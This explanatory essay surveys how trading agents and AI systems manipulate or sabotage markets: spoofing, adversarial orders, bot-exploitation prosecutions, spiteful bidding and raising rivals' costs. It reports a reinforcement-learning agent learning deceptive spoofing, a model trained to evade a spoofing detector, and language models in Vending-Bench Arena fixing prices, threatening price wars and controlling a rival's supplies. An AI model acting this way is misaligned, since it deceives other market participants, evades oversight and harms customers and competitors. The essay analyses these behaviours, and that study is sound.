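Learners could avoid the loss by ignoring the book, but they would give up useful information. To see which mattered more, the researchers let traders choose among eleven strategies and looked for equilibria. Learning from the book was most popular when there were many traders, when the security's value was fairly stable and when traders' own estimates were poor. The table shows three of the markets with 65 traders, and gives a range where the researchers found several equilibria.

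| Changes in value | Traders' own estimates | Learners without spoofing | Learners with spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 94% | 74–80% |
| Moderate | Fair | 56% | 52% |
| Large | Fair | 32–37% | 0% |

Most learners in the first two markets kept using the order book despite some deception because it gave them better information. In the third market, the book went out of date quickly and was already a weak guide, and spoofing made it not worth reading. Total gains from trade there were about 5% lower than without spoofing because prices no longer reflected what traders could learn from one another. Spoofing can therefore do more damage by causing traders to stop using information than by distorting their trades.

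A trader can also ignore only part of the order book, such as one of the price levels behind the best bid and best ask, where spoofers tend to place their orders. Learners did almost as well without one of these levels because they relied mainly on the best bid and best ask. However, a spoofer can respond by moving its orders to a different level.

Spoofing is less risky for the spoofer in the model than in real markets, because the spoofer reacts instantly and its false orders are never filled. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in simulated markets with high liquidity, where traders can buy and sell large amounts without moving the price much.

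### A profit-seeking program discovers spoofing

Coscia deliberately asked for a decoy, and Wang and colleagues programmed their agent to spoof. Byrd tested whether a program trained only to make money would find the same strategy. The simulated market contained 1,000 traders that did not react to the order book and 10 fast ones that used it to predict short-term price movements. The learning agent could buy immediately, place a waiting order slightly below the current price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

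Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing, using the actions of a hand-written spoofing program. The detector gives any sequence of 20 actions a score from 0 to 1. The table lists each agent's average daily profit in dollars, the average result of the fast order-book traders, and the detector's score.

| Agent | Agent's profit | Order-book traders | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 517 | −1,654 | 0.000 |
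| Learner that could only buy, sell or wait | 405 | −1,776 | 0.000 |
| Learner with every action | 61,764 | −756,587 | 0.755 |
| Same learner, suspicious actions made less likely | 21,871 | −83,964 | 0.043 |
| Same learner, suspicious profits reduced | 19,987 | −86,130 | 0.072 |

With every action available, the agent learned to spoof, and with smaller waiting orders it earned up to about $121,000 a day. It bought, placed large bids, sold at the higher price and cancelled the bids, a sequence that was deceptive even though no single action was improper. The available actions made this sequence easy to find, because one of them refreshed a waiting order to keep it near the best bid, as the hand-written spoofer did. A program that had to choose every price and quantity itself would find the sequence much harder to discover.

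The last two rows show Byrd's attempts to discourage spoofing. In one, the detector checked each possible next action and made the suspicious ones less likely. In the other, the reward for a profit r was r(1 − d), where d was the detector's score, so a trade that scored 0.9 earned a tenth of its normal reward. Both methods kept about a third of the profit and brought the detector's score close to zero.

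Byrd concludes that these agents made good profits without learning to spoof. That conclusion is open to doubt because the two agents still earned about forty times as much as the honest ones, and the order-book traders still lost around $85,000 a day, compared with less than $2,000 in a market with an honest agent. The agents may have found a fair strategy that the honest ones missed, or a milder kind of manipulation that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

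### Would a real market teach the same lesson?

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas studied this question with a mathematical model of a market maker, a trader who earns money by continually offering both to buy and to sell. The trader in their model also dislikes holding a large stock of the asset. They worked out this trader's best strategy, reasoning that a good enough learning algorithm would eventually reach it. Although the model had no "spoof" action, the best strategy could include placing a large order on one side and then an order on the other side that the first order made more likely to trade.

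When the model used Nasdaq data, there were conditions for every stock examined in which an algorithm would learn to place false orders, provided that its owner was sufficiently willing to hold stock. This was less likely when the gap between the best bid and ask was narrower. When two market makers used learning algorithms, the algorithms could learn to take advantage of each other's false orders, which combines sabotage of other traders with something close to collusion.

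The conclusion has two weaknesses. It assumes that a false order affects other traders in the same way as a genuine one, though an extension of the model allows the order to fail some of the time. The definition of spoofing is also broad. It includes cases where the market maker expects to resell quickly at a profit if the large order is filled, and such an order is hard to call false.

Even where manipulation would be profitable, an algorithm may not find it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studied manipulation through real trades that push the price. Neither reinforcement learning nor a more traditional statistical method could identify the opportunity when prices were very volatile, and the traditional method did better than reinforcement learning when prices were calmer. Real markets are noisy, and an algorithm that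 experiments in them loses money on its mistakes, so learning to manipulate may be considerably harder there than in Byrd's simulation. A firm that trains its algorithm in a simulator first would avoid those losses.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) gives a more alarming account, concluding from earlier research that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". Its evidence comes largely from simulations, and one of its main examples is a model that learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. According to Byrd's description of that research, the researchers deliberately trained the model to escape a detector. The example therefore shows that a dishonest firm could build such a model, but it is little evidence of what an honest firm might build by mistake.

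### Language models as traders

Nandi and colleagues tested two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated trading sessions. The models had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as market makers, and they made a decision every minute for 12 minutes. Surveillance rules checked for large orders that a model cancelled after trading on the other side of the market, layered orders, and trades in which a model bought from itself.

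All the alerts were for self-trading, and none were for spoofing. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions with no conduct reminder or order filter, and Haiku did so in 3 of 240 unfiltered sessions. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would escape the rules, it refused in all 240 rounds.

The language models probably behaved differently from Byrd's agent more because of training than intelligence. Byrd's agent practised for ten simulated days and repeated whatever had been profitable. The language models made twelve decisions per session and were not trained on their profits, so they had little chance to discover that false orders are profitable. A firm that trained a language model on trading profit would recreate Byrd's conditions, and these sessions don't show that the model would still avoid placing false orders.

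### Manipulating a benchmark

A trader can also manipulate a price to profit from other contracts tied to it. A financial benchmark is a published figure, often an average of recent trades, that determines payments under other contracts. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which one trader holds such contracts. The trader uses a simple fixed strategy in some versions and deep reinforcement learning in others.

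The manipulator did worse in the market, but its gain from the benchmark more than made up for it. The other parties to its contracts paid for that gain, and they might never have traded in the market. The learning agent manipulated without being told to, but the researchers had given it a position that made manipulation profitable. A firm can create the same incentive unintentionally by judging a trading program on the value of everything the firm owns.

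### Small orders that fool a price model

The false bids in the worked example were nine times as large as the genuine ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) tested whether much smaller, carefully chosen orders could mislead a neural network. They trained models on 2019 order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model used a minute of data to predict whether the price ten seconds later would be higher, lower or about the same.

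The models also take a size-weighted price as input, but theirs weights each price by its own quantity. The 90 false bids in the example would lower this estimate from 100.50 to about 100.09. The direction of the change matters little for a neural network, because it learns from past data what tends to follow each pattern.

The attacker used the model's calculations to work out which extra orders would change its prediction most. For one model for Ford stock, accuracy fell from 36.6% to about 7%. The false orders made up 0.4% of the quantity in the book and would have cost about $24,000 if all of them had traded. The attacker's average loss from orders that did trade was under $1, before fees. Random orders worth over $2 million were much less effective, reducing accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

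This attacker knew the model's internal details and what the market was about to do, which would be impossible in practice. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used one model to prepare fixed sequences of orders in advance, then tried them on other models with new data. The best sequence made a different type of network give the attacker's chosen answer in 40% of the cases where the network would otherwise have correctly given another answer. An attacker using such a sequence doesn't need to foresee the market or have access to the rival's model. As with the ring attack in Go, a weakness found in one system was also present in others.

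The financial damage is harder to judge. Before any attack, the models were right only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. They were simple test cases, whereas a trading firm would combine its predictions with other data and limits on what its program may do. The attacks also had much less effect on Nvidia. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so an attacker could not make such fine adjustments cheaply.

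The experiments' main limitation is that they replayed historical data. The false orders changed the model's input, but no other trader could respond by cancelling an order, trading against the false ones or changing the price. In a live market, those responses might make a prepared sequence of false orders ineffective, or amplify its effect if several firms' models made the same mistake at once.

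## Profiting from a bot's predictable rule: two prosecutions

Besides spoofing, a trader can profit from a program by learning its rule and then making trades that lead it to buy or sell at a bad price. Courts in Norway and the United States have had to decide whether people who did this were criminals or just better traders. The exploited programs in both cases were fairly simple, but the same question would arise if an AI agent found the weakness.

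### A robot that moved its price after every trade

In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, each found a weakness in how a market-making program priced certain thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The program was run by Timber Hill, a brokerage firm. According to the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), the program raised both its buying and its selling price when someone bought from it, and lowered both when someone sold to it, however few shares had changed hands.

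Suppose the program offers to buy up to 1,000 shares at 99 kroner and sell up to 1,000 at 100, and moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade. The trader buys a large block, pushes the price up with tiny purchases, and then sells everything back. The figures here are invented, but the stages follow the judgment.

| Trade | Price | Trader pays (−) or receives (+) | Program's next buying and selling prices |
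|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | 100 | −100,000 | 100 and 101 |
| Buy 10 | 101 | −1,010 | 101 and 102 |
| Buy 10 | 102 | −1,020 | 102 and 103 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | −1,030 | 103 and 104 |
| Buy 10 | 104 | −1,040 | 104 and 105 |
| Sell 1,000 | 104 | +104,000 | 103 and 104 |
| Sell 40 | 103 | +4,120 | 102 and 103 |

The trader ends up with no shares and a profit of 4,020 kroner. The program's flaw is that it moves its prices as far for ten shares as for a thousand. If it moved them by 1 krone per 1,000 shares traded, the four small purchases would raise them by 0.04 kroner in total, and the trader would lose 39 kroner on the same trades.

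The men also did the reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the block back. Either way, they had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader disturbed the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. The indictment listed 42 episodes for Veiby, who made 243,000 kroner before fees, and 30 for Larsen, who made 156,442, an average of a little over 5,000 kroner an episode. Information Age reported that Larsen said he had not set out to "trick the robot" and that its behaviour became plain after a few trades against it.

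### Conviction and acquittal in Norway

The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. In October 2010 Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby and Larsen suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner from them, respectively. Veiby's lawyer told the Financial Times that predicting the computer's prices "does not make them responsible for what the computer did", according to *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm*. An appeal court acquitted the men in 2011, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

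The two sides agreed that the trades fitted the law's definition of market manipulation. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, found that the small purchases, though real trades, gave a misleading signal of demand and produced an artificial price, because they were made to move the price and not to acquire shares. But Webster also held that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary, accepted trading, and that courts therefore had to exempt conduct the legislature had not meant to punish.

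Webster placed the two men's trading in that category, though "with doubt". Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the trading as generally accepted. The men had traded openly and given no false information. They were small traders, and because they left most of the shares on offer unbought, other traders had little reason to think the price should be higher. Their trading had also done the market some good, since Timber Hill eventually dropped its irrational rule.

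Webster's broadest argument was that a firm that saves money by automating its trades may sensibly accept some losses to people who work out its program, because a better program could cost more than those losses. Webster was reluctant to use criminal penalties to restrict how other investors adapt to a program its owner has chosen to run.

Judge Tønder, dissenting, thought this overlooked a difference between programs and people. A human trader who priced shares this way would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program repeated its mistake for months because the people responsible for it hadn't noticed. The men had revealed a flaw, but they had also used it until the authorities caught them, when they could have reported it to the financial regulator. Tønder doubted that their openness counted for much.

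Tønder's strongest point is about the effect on people other than Timber Hill. Each episode put a false price into a public market. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR, a Norwegian bank, contacted the exchange several times because price swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's own products. The trading halt also suggests that the disturbance was not trivial. The majority's argument applies better to Timber Hill, which risked a loss by running a poor program, than to bystanders who relied on the price and had accepted no such risk.

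Under the test for sabotage, the trades resemble the ring attack on KataGo. They would have gained nothing against a program that priced sensibly, but they did not make Timber Hill's program worse at pricing. Market makers also compete on setting good prices. The traders therefore seem to have outwitted Timber Hill rather than sabotaged it, even if the artificial prices wronged someone else.

### How a sandwich bot makes money

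The American case concerned a program itself built to exploit predictable trades. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Computers called validators take turns adding batches of transactions, called blocks, to the record. Anyone can see many transactions before they are added, and their order within a block affects the price each one gets.

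A sandwich bot looks for a large purchase in the queue, buys the same token just before it and sells just after. Suppose a token costs $100, and its price rises by $1 with each token bought and falls by $1 with each one sold. A customer buying five tokens would normally pay $510. If a bot buys five first, also for $510, the customer has to pay $535. The bot then sells its five for $535, making a profit of $25, the same amount the customer overpaid.

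The bot depends on the order of the trades, because if it buys and the customer's purchase does not follow, it may be unable to sell at a profit, or at all. Validators can use software called MEV-Boost to have specialists order the transactions and assemble the block. MEV stands for "maximum extractable value", the extra profit available from choosing and ordering transactions. An intermediary called a relay passes the finished block to the validator and is supposed to keep the contents hidden until the validator commits to the block.

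### Twelve seconds in April 2023

Prosecutors accused Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of using this arrangement against the bots. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes the accusation that the brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited for the network to choose one to add a block. They then offered to buy rarely traded tokens as bait for bots belonging to three traders. The bots spent about $25 million on the tokens, which were meant for immediate resale.

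The brothers used a bug to see the block before it was final, and replaced their purchases with sales. They got the bots' money, and the bots were left with tokens that hardly anyone wanted. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, reports that there were eight bait transactions and that prosecutors said the whole exchange took about 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

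The charges included wire fraud, which under US law requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it. The dispute was therefore about whether the brothers had made such a statement, and to whom.

Prosecutors said nearly every step was a trick. The brothers designed the bait for these particular bots, whose owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades had they known what would follow. The brothers also sent the relay an invalid signature to make it reveal the block. MEV-Boost had no terms of service, but according to its specifications it was meant to stop validators from modifying blocks. Its developer, Flashbots, fixed the bug within 24 hours.

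The defence answered that an offer to buy is not a promise about where the purchase will appear in a block. It compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who had borrowed from the trading platform Mango Markets against holdings whose price he had inflated. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that a judge overturned Eisenberg's fraud conviction partly because the platform had no rule against manipulation and did not formally require borrowers to repay loans. Prosecutors had appealed against that ruling by the time of the brothers' hearing in early 2026.

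### What honest validation means

Prosecutors also argued that a validator has a duty to be honest. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the right to use cryptocurrency networks, replied in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections* that "honest" has a narrow technical meaning on a blockchain. In that sense, a validator is honest, whatever its motives, if it obeys rules that software can check, such as not spending the same coins twice. The brief argued that everyone expects validators to seek as much profit as those rules allow, so punishing the brothers under a vaguer standard would deny them fair notice of what the law forbids.

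The brothers' validator did break a rule that software could check, which is a problem for this argument. It proposed two conflicting blocks, and Ethereum automatically took some of its deposit, a penalty known as slashing. Coin Center treats slashing as a price that a validator may choose to pay, and James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer called it a "disincentive" when Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether it worked like a rule. Neither description is fully convincing, because a football team that gives away a penalty has still committed a foul, even if it thinks the foul was worth it. But a foul is not usually a crime, and slashing a validator for proposing two blocks does not show that anyone lied to the bots.

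After a trial of about a month, the jury could not agree on a verdict, and Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them. On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and the related conspiracy charges. Chowdhary reports that there will be no retrial.

Clarke found that the brothers had given the relay false information, but that this information "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" because the relay never checked it. The scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost without being fraud. Clarke also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke stressed that the question was not whether the conduct was right or moral,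 or whether it broke some other law.

### Can anyone deceive a bot?

The ruling on the relay makes sense if the relay is compared to a guard who lets everyone through without looking at their passes. Someone who shows this guard a forged pass has tried to deceive him, but the forgery isn't why they got through. The ruling is still awkward for software, because using a false message to exploit a program that reads and relies on it can be fraud, while the owner of a program that never checks may not have that protection. Owners therefore have a reason to make their programs check what they receive, though programs that don't check are also the easiest to exploit.

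Unlike the relay, the bots reacted to what the brothers sent. Their owners were certainly mistaken about what would happen, but people can be mistaken without being told anything false. As bait, the brothers sent offers to buy tokens, and the bots predicted a chance to resell. The defence's reading is reasonable because nobody had guaranteed the order of the trades. The prosecution's reading is also reasonable, since the brothers sent the offers to prompt that prediction and intended to replace them.

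Michael Coscia's decoy orders worked in much the same way, but US law specifically forbids spoofing in futures markets. A court can therefore ask whether someone sent a signal that the rules prohibit, or whether a false message changed what the program did, without deciding whether a program can hold a false belief.

Larsen and Veiby have a better claim than the brothers to have deceived nobody. They completed every trade at a price the program offered, and did not alter any trade after the program had responded. The brothers let the bots commit their money, then changed the transactions that the bots' trades depended on. That is more like moving the pieces after the opponent has played than setting a trap in a game. It prevented the bots from completing their own strategy, which makes it closer to sabotage, although the acquittal means that it was not wire fraud.

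### The loser's conduct and the market's rules

Coin Center emphasised that the bots' owners were competitors who profited at the expense of ordinary users. This may reduce sympathy for them, but it is a weak defence, because a person can wrong someone who has wronged others. Webster made a better argument about Timber Hill, that an owner who lets a program trade automatically accepts some risk that others will work out its rule. This argument applies more easily to the Norwegian trades than to the American ones. A bot's owner might expect a rival to set bait, but could reasonably expect MEV-Boost to keep the block hidden, which was part of its purpose.

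The Norwegian majority acquitted even though the law's wording covered the trades, citing market custom and the lack of serious harm. In the New York acquittal, by contrast, the absence of a rule against the conduct helped the defence. Clarke's ruling in New York is the weaker evidence that such conduct is fair, because the judge expressly left that question open.

The two cases would also apply differently to a program that discovered the tactic by itself. Norway's test for manipulation was mainly the effect of a trade, so a trader could break the law without intending to manipulate anything. In an American fraud case, prosecutors would need to identify a person who meant to deceive, perhaps someone who trained or deployed the program.

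A trading platform could respond to the American ruling by forbidding baiting bots or altering blocks in its terms of use, but this would help only if the terms bind those who trade there. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm's note on AI agents in cryptocurrency markets, points out that such terms usually take effect when a person visits a website or clicks "I agree". An agent may trade on many platforms to carry out one general instruction, and its owner may never see the terms of any of them.

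## Raising a rival's costs in auctions and supply markets

A program that analyzes its market correctly and follows a sensible rule can still lose if a competitor makes its inputs more expensive. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The competitor might persuade suppliers to refuse the rival's orders, lobby for a regulation that is costlier for the rival to meet, or bid up the price of something the competitor does not want itself.

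### Why not simply undercut the rival?

A firm can also attack a rival through predatory pricing, selling at a loss to drive the rival out and charging more afterwards. The firm takes a certain loss first and gains only if the rival leaves and nobody replaces it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that raising the rival's costs avoids this problem. A rival with higher costs soon produces less, so the attacker can raise its own price or sell more even if the rival never leaves.

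Raising a rival's costs can also be cheap. In a price war, a large firm loses money faster than a smaller rival because it sells more units, so it needs large reserves. By contrast, a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out while costing a firm that already meets it almost nothing.

An invented market shows the difference. Buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p. A group of small firms supplies p − 20 units, because their first unit costs 20 to make and each further unit costs 1 more than the one before. One large firm makes every unit for 20 and supplies the rest. Its best price is 40, which earns it 800. Now suppose it can raise the small firms' costs by 10 per unit by spending an extra 2 on each of its own. The table compares raising their costs with cutting its price until the small firms produce equally little.

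| Large firm's strategy | Price | Small firms' output | Large firm's output | Large firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Undercutting | 33.50 | 13.5 | 53 | 715.50 |
| Raising rivals' costs | 43.50 | 13.5 | 43 | 924.50 |

Undercutting reduces the large firm's profit by 84.50, while raising the small firms' costs increases it by 124.50. Buyers pay less in a price war but more when costs rise, so raising rivals' costs often brings them no benefit to weigh against the harm to competitors.

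The strategy is profitable if it raises the price at which the large firm can sell its original output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Here that price rises by 5, so the strategy is profitable if it costs the firm less than 5 per unit. The price would rise less if buyers could easily do without the product, because they would stop buying instead of paying more.

Spending 2 per unit would be a pure loss if the small firms' costs stayed the same, so this is sabotage. Advertising is a less clear case because a campaign may force weaker competitors to spend more in response, but it usually brings in customers as well. Salop and Scheffman suggest that a campaign could be profitable even if it attracted no new demand, and it would clearly be sabotage only in that case.

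They also describe a case closer to collusion. If newcomers can't easily enter an industry and customers have few alternatives, a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the industry's profits, because prices may go up by more than average costs. Customers then pay for both the higher costs and the higher profits, and it's possible that no competitor is worse off.

### Bidding to make the winner pay more

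In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who cares only about its own profit does best to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. But a losing bid can still set the winner's price, so a bidder who expects to lose can make the winner pay more by bidding higher.

Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, worked out how bidders behave when they want this. Each bidder tries to maximise

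(1 − a) × own profit − a × rival's profit.

When a is 0, the bidder cares only about its own profit. When a is 0.25, it would give up $1 to cost its rival anything over $3. Suppose two bidders share the same a, and the item's value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, a bidder who values the item at v bids

(v + a) / (1 + a).

A bidder with v = 0.6 and a = 0.25 bids 0.68. With the same a, a bidder who values the item at 0 bids 0.20, and one who values it at 1 bids 1. Bidders overbid most when they value the item least, because they will probably lose and not have to pay the price they inflated.

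Suppose the rival follows the formula too. If the rival values the item at more than 0.6, which has a 40% chance, it wins with or without the spiteful bidder's extra 0.08, but the extra raises the price it pays from 0.60 to 0.68. If the rival's value is between 0.5 and 0.6, it bids between 0.60 and 0.68, so the extra 0.08 makes the spiteful bidder win an item worth 0.6 to it and overpay by 0.04 on average. This also saves the rival from a loss, because the rival was bidding more than the item was worth to it too. Averaged over all the rival's possible values, the extra 0.08 costs the spiteful bidder 0.004 and the rival 0.027.

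The risk is greater for a bidder that misjudges the competition. If it pushes up the price because it thinks a rival is desperate for the item, but the rival has already lost interest, it will end up buying the item itself.

The seller gains from spiteful bidding. In the example, average revenue rises from 0.333 with ordinary bidders to 0.467 with spiteful ones. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, average revenue would rise only to 0.381. A loser there cannot increase the winner's payment, so a bidder can hurt a rival only by winning. The same bidder would therefore offer 0.34 instead of the usual 0.30. Brandt and colleagues found that second-price auctions bring in more than first-price ones even when bidders are only slightly spiteful. An auction house paid by commission therefore has little financial reason to discourage spiteful bidding.

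The number a can represent two motives. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, which extends the analysis to bidders with different degrees of spite, notes that spite can come from psychological causes or from the long-term benefits of making competitors worse off. A spiteful bid is sabotage if the bidder expects to gain later from the rival's loss, and spite in the ordinary sense if not. The bids alone would not be enough to tell which it was, though a firm's plans or an agent's written reasoning might be.

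### Draining an advertiser's budget

Search engines auction advertising places on their results pages. In a common version, advertisers bid an amount per click, the highest bidder gets the top place, and each advertiser pays the bid of the one directly below. The advertiser in second place can therefore raise its bid to one cent below the top bid without paying more, which forces the top advertiser to pay almost its full bid. *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions* (Zhou and Lukose, 2006) named this practice and said that the auction systems of the time allowed it.

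In their example, a click is worth $1.00 to one advertiser and 50 cents to a second, and the top place gets twice as many clicks as the one below. The first bids $1.00, the second 50 cents and a third advertiser 10 cents. For every click on the top place, the first advertiser makes a profit of 50 cents and the second, with half the clicks, makes 20 cents. If the second raises its bid to 99 cents, it still pays 10 cents a click and makes the same profit, but the first advertiser's profit falls to 1 cent a click.

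The first advertiser can hit back by bidding 98 cents. That moves it down to second place, where it pays 10 cents a click, and leaves its attacker at the top paying 98 cents for clicks worth 50. The attacker then bids 97 cents to escape, and the two keep undercutting each other until their bids reach 56 and 55 cents. The first advertiser is back on top with a profit of 45 cents, the same as it could make in second place, so it stops. Compared with the start, it has lost 5 cents, the search engine has gained 5, and the attacker has gained nothing.

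The attack makes business sense if it drains the rival's budget. Advertisers normally set a daily or monthly limit and drop out of the auction when they reach it. The attacker in the example could then take the top place for 10 cents a click and make 40 cents instead of 20. A budget of $55 would pay for 110 clicks at 50 cents each, 100 clicks at 55 cents, or only 55 clicks at 99 cents. Most of the damage therefore depends on the victim being slow to respond. When the rival has a budget to drain, vindictive bidding is sabotage, since it has no direct benefit and makes money only if the rival drops out.

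Zhou and Lukose looked for signs of the practice in bids on 55 search terms related to "inkjet", a very competitive market. About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart. This is weak evidence, because an advertiser that only wants to move up one place may also bid a cent more than the current holder. The researchers also found a company whose software offered a bidding rule called "Gap Jammer", which they identified as vindictive bidding. The rule is better evidence of intent, but its existence does not show how many customers used it.

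Two advertisers who bid this way against each other can always reach a pair of bids that neither wants to change, but with three or more there may be no such set of bids. Zhou and Lukose read the bids from a public tool, and an attacker that can't see them has to experiment. If it bids too high, it takes the top place itself and may pay more per click than a click is worth to it. An AI agent could adjust bids faster than a person, which would help an attacker find the right bid and a victim avoid the attack.

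### Vending machines at the same location

Supply markets give an agent other ways to affect a rival's costs, because it can talk to the rival and trade with it. The startup Andon Labs runs language models in a simulation where they have to talk and trade. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers overcharge, delay deliveries or go out of business. The model is told that its score will be its final bank balance.

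In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. The agents could also report one another to management.

Scoring in the Arena is individual, so an agent gets no direct reward for finishing ahead of the others. Unlike the contestants in Lazear's tournament model, it gains from a rival's failure only through the customers they share. That gain can still be large because, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a machine whose costs are slightly too high may sell very little.

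The table lists Solo and Arena balances for the models in two recent rounds. The two types of balance are not comparable, because competition for customers lowers prices and sales. Arena balances also depend on the opponents, so those from July and September are not comparable either.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | July 2026 |
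| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | – | About $3,200 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September 2026 |

Some press reports confused the solo and Arena results. Vending Times, a trade publication, wrote that Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that was its solo score. In the Arena, it came second to GPT-5.6 Sol. The error makes it look as though Opus 5 won because of how it treated its competitors.

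### Controlling a competitor's supplies

Andon Labs says the best models in the solo test tend to be good at finding cheap stock, through persistent negotiation or better suppliers. An agent could therefore undermine one of the main things that make this business succeed by making a rival's stock more expensive. It might recommend an overpriced supplier if the rival asked for advice, or become the rival's supplier itself.

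In the second plan, an agent might buy cans of soda for $1.00 while its rival buys them for $1.20. The agent can win the customers by charging $1.19, for a profit of 19 cents a can. It then offers to supply the rival for $1.15, and the rival accepts and stops dealing with its old supplier. Some weeks later, the agent raises its wholesale price to $1.60. Until the rival finds another source, it can't charge less than $1.60 without losing money, so the agent can raise its own retail price to $1.59. Its profit is now 59 cents a can, and customers pay 40 cents more.

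Little of this is sabotage at first, since the agent earns 15 cents on every can it supplies and the rival saves 5. Even the later price rise could be hard bargaining, because a wholesaler earns more per can by charging more. A better sign of sabotage is the agent giving up wholesale profit. If the rival stops buying at $1.60, the agent earns nothing as a wholesaler, and the price makes sense only because it weakens a competitor. Salop and Scheffman likewise describe such a squeeze as a firm sacrificing profit on the input to gain more from selling the finished product.

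Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 considering a plan to earn money from a competitor while creating "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs says the aim was to dictate the competitor's prices. The plan mixes ordinary business with sabotage, since the model considered profit from the trade as well as control. The quote is stronger evidence of the model's intent than of any damage done. Fable 5 finished last of the three models in its Arena games, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

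Andon Labs reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, went beyond planning and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Vending Times, Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler in July and used discounts and pricing pressure against its competitors.

The effect of dictating a rival's price depends on how high that price is. If a wholesaler offers a discount only if the rival charges customers as much as it does, both machines may earn more at customers' expense. This is a cartel enforced through the discount. If the wholesaler forces the rival's price so far above its own that the rival loses its customers, the arrangement is sabotage. An agent could also turn a cartel into sabotage by lowering its own price after the rival has agreed to keep a high one.

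A supplier has limited power over a rival in this simulation, because the rival can search for another wholesaler and order by email. But deliveries take time, and a trusted supplier can fail without warning. Because an empty machine earns nothing, an agent that has just lost its main supplier may have to accept a competitor's terms for a while.

### Cartels, threats and broken truces

The agents' misconduct towards one another was mostly collusion, not sabotage. In one case, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, at the customers' expense.

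Across five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started a price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices, and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which might explain some of the difference, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

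Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against agents that did not keep to the agreed prices. In one message it warned that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that their competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". This is predatory pricing, an older strategy that, unlike raising a rival's costs, requires large reserves. A price war would have harmed the competitor, but the threat was meant to hold the cartel together by getting the competitor to charge more.

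Andon Labs found no deception or use of supply leverage by Opus 4.8 in these simulations, but it did find price-fixing, less often than before, and the threats that went with it. Anderson goes further, reporting that lying, cartels and threats disappeared in that model.

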